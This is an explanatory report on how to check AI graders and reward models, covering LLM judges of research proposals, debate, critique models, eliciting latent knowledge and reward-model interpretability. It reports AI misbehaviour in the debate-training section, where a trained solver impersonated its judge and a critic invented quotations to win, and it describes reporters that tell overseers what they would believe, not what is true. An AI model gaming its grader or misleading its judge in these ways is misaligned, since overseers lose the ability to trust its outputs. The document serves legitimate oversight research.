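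The proposals came from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers give a separate score for soundness. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and roughly agreed. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped the rest. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out the results. This gave 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

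Twelve models judged the proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt was a request for a structured assessment, and the strict prompt was an instruction to reject a proposal unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The table shows results for three of the models and the average of all twelve.

| Model | Unsound approved, standard | Sound approved, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound approved, strict |
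|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut approval of sound proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

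Leniency alone would do little harm if the company only wanted to rank proposals. The difference between a judge's approval rates for sound and unsound proposals matters more. On average, that difference was 17.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16.3 under the strict one. So the strict prompt made the models approve less often without making them better at telling good proposals from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception; its difference rose from 25.4 points to 38.6.

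Suppose a company has 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound, so about 10% of a random selection would be sound. A judge with the average error rates under the standard prompt would approve 758 proposals, and 12% of those would be sound. Under the strict prompt it would approve 215, of which 17% would be sound, but it would reject 64 of the 100 sound proposals.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, so their scores could reflect flaws that nobody could have spotted in the plan. To test this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound, compared with 65.3% when the reviewers' labels were used for the same 327 proposals. The reviewers' knowledge of the results therefore doesn't explain the models' leniency. But only one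 researcher judged each proposal, so we can't tell from this test how often people agree with each other, or how close any model came to that ceiling.

Several other explanations for the leniency also failed. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 papers appeared were about as lenient on those papers as on the whole set. A system that looked up related literature still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its best setting. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the share of unsound proposals approved rose from 69% at 2 billion parameters to 81% at 35 billion.

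The models detect gross faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. But the models miss subtler flaws, which matters for a grader used in training because the policy will quickly stop making mistakes that reduce its reward and keep making the others.

### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

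Developers who need a reward model usually compare candidates on a public benchmark first. A typical benchmark is a fixed set of requests, each with responses whose quality ranking is known, and the score is how often the reward model ranks the better response first.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark. Most of its questions offer one good response and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%, rather than the 50% expected with two responses. Its subjects include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, where many had already scored close to the maximum.

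Malik and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with how well the reward models worked in use. The scores predicted performance well for best-of-N sampling. They were less reliable for reinforcement learning, where some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies, particularly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

It makes sense that best-of-N is easier to predict than training. With a modest number of candidates, the reward model scores ordinary responses much like those in the benchmark and only has to pick the best. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, and a benchmark's fixed set of responses may contain no examples of it. The photograph grader was 98.9% accurate before training, so it would have done very well on a benchmark.

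Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if its scores for the policy's responses barely differ. Suppose one reward model gives a sound plan 6 and a rough plan 3, and another gives them 3.003 and 3. Both rank the plans correctly. But in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the size of each update scales with the difference in scores, so training with the second takes about a thousand times as many updates for the same effect. Algorithms that rescale the scores within each group of responses reduce this problem. The difference in scores also depends on which responses the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

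The earlier experiments with story judges and simulated robots fit this picture, since in both the more accurate grader sometimes trained the worse policy.

A low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a grader. The surest way to compare high-scoring graders is to train a policy with each one and have people judge the results, but this takes far more resources than running a benchmark. A short training run needs fewer, but it may stop before training exposes the grader's weaknesses. Goel and colleagues saw their two graders diverge only after about 120 training steps.

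### Combining a few human labels with many machine grades

Suppose the diamond company wants to know how good its current policy's plans are on average. Experts can judge 200 plans, which gives an unbiased but imprecise answer. The grader can score 10,000, which gives a precise answer that may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way of using both. In its simplest form, the estimate is

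average grader score on all 10,000 plans − average of (grader score − human score) on the 200

If the grader's average is 6.8 and it scores the 200 plans an average of 1.5 points higher than the experts do, the estimate is 5.3. Subtracting the 1.5 points removes the grader's bias, whatever its cause, as long as the 200 plans are a random sample of the 10,000.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the grader's scores track the experts'. Suppose human and machine scores both have a standard deviation of 2, while the differences between them have a standard deviation of 1. The average of the experts' 200 scores alone would have a standard error of 2/√200, or 0.14. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.07, about what the company would get from 740 human judgements. Even if the grader's scores are much too high, the gain is the same as long as the excess is constant, because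 a constant excess cancels out.

An unreliable grader can make the estimate worse. If its scores were unrelated to the experts', the standard deviation of the differences would be about 2.8 and the standard error would rise to 0.20. The usual remedy is to multiply the grader's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to suit the data. A weight of 0 ignores the grader altogether. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of machine grades, n human judgements are worth

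n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine scores.

That may not help much at present for judging research. The average error rates that Ho and colleagues found under the standard prompt imply a correlation of about 0.24 between a model's verdicts and the labels. With such a model's verdicts added, 200 human judgements would be as informative as about 212 alone. With GPT-5.4, which separated sound from unsound proposals best under that prompt, they would be as informative as about 236. A company with graders like these would gain more by paying for another 40 human judgements than by running the models on any number of extra proposals.

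The method is also designed to estimate averages, so it doesn't replace the check on the highest-scoring plans. If one plan in 1,000 is overrated by 9 points, the average changes by only 0.009, and a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such plan. The company could know its policy's average quality very precisely and still pick a photograph from the next 10,000 plans.

The company also cannot measure the grader's bias once and keep subtracting it. In the diamond training run, the gap between the grader's average score and the true value rose from 0.01 before training to 6.43 after eight rounds. Subtracting the old figure from the new scores would leave the estimate more than six points too high, so people have to judge new plans as the policy changes.

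## What if the human judges cannot tell good plans from bad ones?

Checking a grader against human judgement only works if the humans are right. Suppose experts judge 1,000 plans for making diamonds, and 50 of the plans would produce cubic zirconia that the experts mistake for diamond. A grader that recognises real diamonds disagrees with the experts about those 50, so it scores 95%. A grader that has learned to predict what the experts will approve scores 100%. A company choosing by score would pick the grader that predicts approval, and checking more plans in the same way would only make the company more confident in its choice. Unlike experts' preference for long answers, this error doesn't go away when they take more care, because they can't see any difference between the two kinds of stone.

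### Reporting what is true and reporting what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit AI safety group, analyse this problem using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. A prediction model takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of those might replace the diamond with a fake, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

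To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the swap in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

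Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the prediction model's internal state into human terms. For example, if the model represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

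| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft, visible on camera | No | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes |

If people label only the cases they are sure about, both reporters fit every label. If they also label the hidden theft, they get it wrong, and the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistake.

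Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method once they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. Their argument therefore doesn't show how likely training is to produce the human simulator, and they don't predict that it would.

One possible fix is to take the labels from someone better informed, such as a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gives the right answer, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

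AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could then imitate the best judgement people can reach with their help. They think this problem would remain even if debate and similar methods worked as intended, because the prediction model may have learned things that would take far more computing power to discover and explain in human terms.

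Changing what training rewards faces similar objections. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the prediction model's state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among explanations that a human observer would find plausible.

Helping people to judge better is still useful, because the two reporters give different answers only where people are fooled.

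### Informed oversight

Sometimes people are fooled because they see too little of a plan. Rohin Shah discussed this in the 2022 debate with Alex Turner. Suppose a plan is to synthesise a DNA sequence and release it in a pond, and the grader sees only the sequence. The grader has little chance of working out what the DNA is for, even though the actor that designed it may have represented its purpose in detail.

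According to Shah, Turner had been imagining a grader that is given only finished plans. Shah agreed that such a grader would be easy to trick. An agent that judges plans by its own values has an advantage, because the part that evaluates a plan can use the same information as the part that wrote it.

Shah's answer was to give the grader that information too. The grader could see all the reasoning that led to the plan, or even the model's entire training history. The informed oversight problem is the task of giving an overseer enough of this information. Shah argued that developers have to solve it whichever kind of agent they build, since training an agent to value diamonds also requires overseers who can tell diamonds from pictures of them.

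People may need help interpreting information as well as access to it. The SmartVault's overseers, for example, can inspect every action in a sequence and still not understand what it does.

### Machine-written critiques

A second model can list a plan's faults for the judge to check. If a plan for growing diamonds never mentions a source of carbon, for example, the judge can confirm the omission much more easily than spot it unaided.

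*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. It used five pairs of models, each with a stronger model that wrote the answers and a weaker one that judged them. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its answer unopposed. In the other condition, a second copy of the stronger model first decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for its own view.

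The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and letting the two copies reply to each other added nothing measurable.

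In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test for both problems before relying on a critic.

How much an AI assistant helps human judges depends on which parts of its work they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with and without help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw its search results and the quotations it had selected. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they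 did not do significantly better than without help. They did better when the fact-checker was right but worse when it was wrong.

When the researchers later repeated the test with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Explanations sometimes help people catch a model's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They scored 48.5% when they saw only a model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw a machine-written explanation, while the model alone scored 60%. But *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that explanations made people faster but less accurate at checking AI answers against a document, because they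 trusted the explanations too much. The results may differ because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation, whereas checking a claim about a long document means going back to the document.

Critiques of research are harder to evaluate because there is no answer key. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Their comments named 260 weaknesses and 132 strengths of the AI reviewers compared with human ones. These counts suggest that AI critics of research still need checking, though they are not an error rate, since people may comment more readily on faults.

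### Debate between two models

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which answer is right. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges, which recruited 507 people for five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

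| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true, went from 51% correct to 49%. Debate, unlike one-sided advice, corrected many mistaken beliefs, but it did not make individual judges clearly better than chance. The percentages for individuals fit 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

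Voting helped more, while discussing the debate in a group added nothing. Confidence helped predict accuracy, as it did for the researchers in TASTE after their discussions. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma became much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant.

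In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, showing people two opposing AI arguments did not improve their accuracy at all.

A judge used in training faces a harder test, because the models learn from its mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, tested debate under these conditions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the debate version, the model being trained played both the solver and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

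Without the critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of them did. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

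The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it rarely conceded late in training, although it was told to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit its judge unless something restrains it. They also expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

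### Splitting a judgement into parts

Someone who can't judge a whole plan may still be able to judge its parts. The diamond company's experts might not know whether a plan will work, but they can check the price of a press or the purity of a seed crystal.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini splits a question into smaller ones, answers each and gives its confidence in each answer. People answer the smaller questions where that confidence is below 0.8 and can overrule the model on the rest. The model then combines all the answers into a final one.

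The researchers used questions on which the model had been least confident. Compared with people working alone, delegation raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult expert questions and 10 on factual questions that required a search. Each figure is based on at most about 30 questions. Delegation did not raise accuracy on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had broken down the topic of a conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

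In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version with Gemini on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. They took the most common answer from three people per question. Accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that a separate run of Gemini had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The share of all questions on which people could have corrected Gemini therefore fell from about 13% to 8%. People also recognised only 84.9% of unsafe plans for an AI agent's actions, down from 89.7%.

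People often had little left to judge for themselves. On one set of questions about culture, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't show that the method caused these changes. But if people tend to repeat a grader's mistakes, their agreement with it is poor evidence that it is right.

Following an AI's advice can still improve people's judgments when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court filings one legal requirement at a time, with an AI recommendation for each. The AI was more accurate on every requirement than people working alone. People followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than the incorrect ones reduced it.

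Splitting a judgement into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and some judgements can't be split into parts that anyone can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about this as much as they do about the overall conclusion.

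The parts may also share an error. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. A judge who examines each experiment separately may not notice the assumption they share.

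### Checking grades against later outcomes

The diamond company could also carry out some plans and have the stones tested. A test that detects cubic zirconia would expose a grader that had only learned to predict approval. Research proposals have no such test, so benchmarks use whatever people can count later.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models information from before a cutoff date, usually January 2025, and asked them to predict what happened afterwards. In one task, a model saw four papers' titles, abstracts and authors, all from the same conference and year, and had to pick the paper with the most citations. Other tasks were to predict which award a paper would win, what a professor would work on next and how well models would do on benchmarks. The models worked offline, so they couldn't look up the answers.

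Gemini 3 Pro, the best of eleven models, answered 55.8% of all the questions correctly when given up to 50 steps to examine the evidence. Being able to search the evidence raised accuracy on citations by about 10 points but made little difference on awards. For papers published after the cutoff, the best model predicted the right one of four award levels 33.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even correct predictions may not reflect good judgement, because when Ye and colleagues had another model examine the attempts, it found signs of luck or guessing in 43.1% of the correct ones.

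TastyBench is a smaller test of research taste, the judgement that guides a researcher's choices when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. The papers are ranked by citation velocity, the rate at which each gained citations over its first 15 months. A language model summarised each paper's main idea without the results, and other models compared the ideas in pairs.

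Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally poor at predicting the ranking, even when told to consider only citation velocity. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its correlation with the true ranking rose to only 0.525 (1 would be perfect). Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test shows little about whether models can recognise a bad idea.

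Citations are also a form of human approval. If a whole field believes a false result, the paper reporting it will collect citations, and a grader that predicts human belief will predict those citations correctly. An award committee can be fooled in the same way. Ye and colleagues note that citations and awards also depend on a paper's visibility and the habits of its field, and can miss work whose importance emerges slowly. They collected their citation counts in November 2025, only months after the papers appeared.

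Past outcomes can also leak into a model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.2% on award questions about papers from before the cutoff and 29.5% on later ones. Most of the models did better on the later papers, though, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Using only new outcomes avoids the leak, but a measure like TastyBench's needs 15 months, and by then training may have led the policy to produce quite different plans.

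Outcomes are also known only for plans that somebody carried out. To find good plans that its grader underrates, the diamond company would have to pay to carry out some that scored poorly. It may be able to afford that for a small batch of diamonds, but no company should release an unknown DNA sequence into a pond to test its grader.

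## Can the criterion be found by examining the grader itself?

Developers can also study what a grader's scores depend on, without checking whether anyone agrees with them. This takes less expertise than judging plans. Someone who can't tell whether a plan would produce diamonds still knows that repeating a paragraph shouldn't raise the plan's score.

### Changing one feature at a time

In a controlled edit, a developer changes one feature of a plan, keeps the rest the same and records the change in score. Two edits are enough to find both weights in the two-feature grader, which scores diamonds mainly by their appearance on camera. Hiding real diamonds from the camera lowers the score from s to 0.1s, while replacing them with a photograph lowers it only to 0.9s.

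Written plans have far more features. Suppose the diamond company makes four separate edits to its press plan, which scored 8.1.

| Edit | New score | Change | Change the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the main steps in a long summary | 8.9 | +0.8 | None |
| Replace "should work" with "will work" | 8.6 | +0.5 | None |
| Multiply the stated cost of electricity by ten | 8.0 | −0.1 | A large fall |
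| Replace the source of carbon with sand | 3.2 | −4.9 | A large fall |

The grader gives a lower score to the plan that uses sand, which contains no carbon. But it also rewards length and confidence, and its score barely changes when a higher cost would leave money for far fewer diamonds. The last two edits matter because a grader can fail by not responding to something important as well as by rewarding the wrong thing. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests for this by turning correct answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into correct ones, then checking whether the score moves in the right direction.

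Developers average the change in score over many plans, because one isn't enough. They usually have a language model make the edits, and it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate this problem in *RATE*. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model gave reviews lower scores for opening with a vowel.

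The solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and the result still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as expected, because both have the corrections. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that the effect of these changes on the score doesn't depend on the feature being tested. A rewriter that adds real caveats when asked for a less confident tone, and deletes them when asked to restore the confident tone, would break the first assumption.

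With this correction, Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect in several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggests, so part of the apparent bias comes from other differences between those responses. One model's developers had tried to remove biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. By the corrected measure, they achieved less than it first seemed, and they may have made the model penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs roughly $60.

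A grader can still have a fault that an average doesn't show. If confident wording adds a point to the scores of bad plans and takes a point from the scores of good ones, the average effect over equal numbers of each is zero, even though the grader scores both kinds wrongly.

### Choosing which features to test

Somebody has to decide what to edit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five biases chosen in advance: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. A grader with none of these biases could still give a high score to a photograph of diamonds.

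A language model can suggest less obvious candidates. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a model looks at pairs of scored responses and proposes what the reward model might be rewarding. The system then adds or removes that behaviour, rescores the response, and keeps only the proposals that pass this test. From 50 pairs, the researchers identified six potential ways to exploit one reward model, but a sample this small will usually miss a rare fault. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) searches for altered responses that would reverse a reward model's preference, and warns that the search may find none.

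Features can also act together. A grader might reward an unsupported table only in a plan that also sounds confident, and editing either feature in a plan that lacks the other would not reveal this. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test. Scoring every token in the vocabulary avoids the choice of what to test, but only for one-word answers. So although a single edit can prove that a grader has a fault, finding no fault with any list of edits doesn't prove that its criterion is right.

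### Looking inside the grader

If developers could see which features a grader uses, they would not have to guess what to edit. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first attempt to apply methods for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. They trained one reward model on a simple game in which an agent earns 1 point for moving onto a goal square. The model was given a picture from before and after each move, and all its training labels were correct.

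They used an attribution map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and found that the model relied almost entirely on the second picture. This was odd because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the first picture shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with pictures made by hand. The model gave nearly 1 point when they deleted the goal, and about 0 when they showed it two goals with the agent on one of them.

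In the Atari game Seaquest, the map highlighted the score display. The display changes as soon as the player scores, so the model could predict reward from it. In Breakout, the display changes one step late, and the model relied on the ball instead.

Policies trained on the faulty goal reward did about as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the game contained an object that erased all the goals, since the agent would head for that. An attribution map can therefore suggest a hypothesis for an edit to test, but neither the map nor the edit shows how much harm the fault will do. (The maps of the CoinRun critic were less conclusive.)

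Reward models for text have a structure that seems to make this easier. The network turns the request and response into a list of numbers h, and the last step is a weighted sum:

r = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. Each component of the network adds something to h, so the score splits exactly into contributions from the components.

These contributions can be a poor guide to which components affect the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) calculated them for 64 components in each of two widely used reward models, then swapped each component's activity between a better and a worse response to see how much the score changed. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects when swapped. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. For one pair of responses, the largest contributions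 came from the last three layers, but swapping those components barely changed the score, while swapping one in the first layer changed it by 30 points.

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since later parts of the network can make up for a missing component. That can't be the whole explanation, because almost nothing comes after the last layer. The last layer may have contributed about equally to both responses. The test used only three pairs per model, but that is enough to show that a large contribution doesn't prove a large effect.

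A probe detects a pattern in a grader's internal numbers that accompanies some feature of the text, such as confident wording. Finding one shows that the information is present, but the score may not depend on it. To test for an effect on the score, Nadaf extracted a direction for each of six concepts and added it to the model's internal state. In the Skywork reward model, all six directions raised the score, including those for confidence and its near-opposite, hedging. But in a test that changed the text itself, the same model scored the more confident versions lower. That second result rests on only two pairs, so it may not hold up. Even so, adding a direction labelled "confidence" needn't have the same effect as making the writing more confident.

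### Deleting a feature to see whether scores change

Such confusion arises partly because a network stores many features in overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them. It rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, and researchers interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. When the autoencoder is applied at the last layer, each feature has a fixed weight in the score. *IR³* (2026) calls the list of features and their weights a reward scorecard. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that its scores can be traced to a small number of features.

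Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on small reward models and picked out 32 that concerned safety. They used these features to find the training comparisons that taught the most about safety, reversed the labels on a small share of them and trained new reward models. Safety scores fell substantially, while scores on ordinary chat barely changed. The researchers had therefore used the features to identify what the labels taught. But they retrained the models instead of deleting the features, so the experiment doesn't show how much the original scores depended on those features.

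Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, did delete features. They compared 500 responses containing formatting marks, such as those for bold text and headings, with plain-text versions of the same responses. They chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero while the reward model was scoring. The table averages the accuracy of six reward models built on Llama. The last row shows a cruder method for comparison, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain responses from the model's internal numbers.

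| Method | Right answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features deleted | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

As expected, deleting the features made the models more accurate when formatting favoured the wrong answer and less accurate when it favoured the right one. Their accuracy hardly changed when the formatting was equal. Subtracting the average difference damaged their judgement of content as well.

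But the deletion removed only part of the bias. If presentation had no effect, all three columns should be about the same. The difference between the first and last was 41.9 percentage points before the deletion and 29.5 after it, so about 70% remained. Other formatting features, or other differences in style such as length, may account for the rest.

The same features can also matter more in one model than in another. Sun and colleagues found features in the Skywork model and deleted the same ones from a model called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer was better formatted, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the right answer was better formatted.

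The dictionary also covers only part of the network. It came from the original Llama model and reproduced the reward models' internal numbers reliably only in the first ten of 32 layers. In a later version of the Skywork model, Nadaf found that the preference between two responses typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. Bold text is easy to detect in the early layers, but a mistaken idea of what makes a budget realistic may not appear until much later, where this dictionary is unreliable.

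As with edits, researchers mostly find what they set out to find. Sun and colleagues started with formatted and plain versions of the same text. *HARVE* (2026) estimates a "hacking direction" from cases where the reward model scored an exploitative response above a good one, so someone must already have collected such cases.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A different approach compares the whole scoring function with another one. It applies most naturally to graders that give a reward at each step of a task. Two rewards can differ greatly without changing which policy is best, so subtracting one from the other doesn't work.

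Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, for example. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each situation s a value Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the diamond company pays 10 points for finished diamonds and nothing earlier, with no discount. It could instead pay 3 points when the press starts running and 7 when the diamonds are finished, which amounts to setting Φ to 3 for a running press and 0 otherwise. The total is still 10. If the actor stops the press, it loses the 3 points, so it can't earn more by starting and stopping it repeatedly. (The reward that kept the Montezuma's Revenge agent on its ladder had no such protection.)

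Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, and the average is over randomly drawn actions A and situations S and S′. Any shaping term cancels out. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, and turns it into a distance:

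D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1. Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much value a developer can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, provided the chosen steps include those the resulting policies will take.

They showed why that condition matters with a reward called Mirage. It matched the true reward in a maze except near one hard-to-reach spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was less than 0.0001 when measured on the steps of an expert policy, and 0.017 on those of a policy that moved at random. Only a mixture of the two policies visited the spot often enough to expose the error, which raised the distance to 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage did very badly, with an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for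 one trained on the true reward. Like the photograph of diamonds, Mirage involves a large error that ordinary test cases almost never include.

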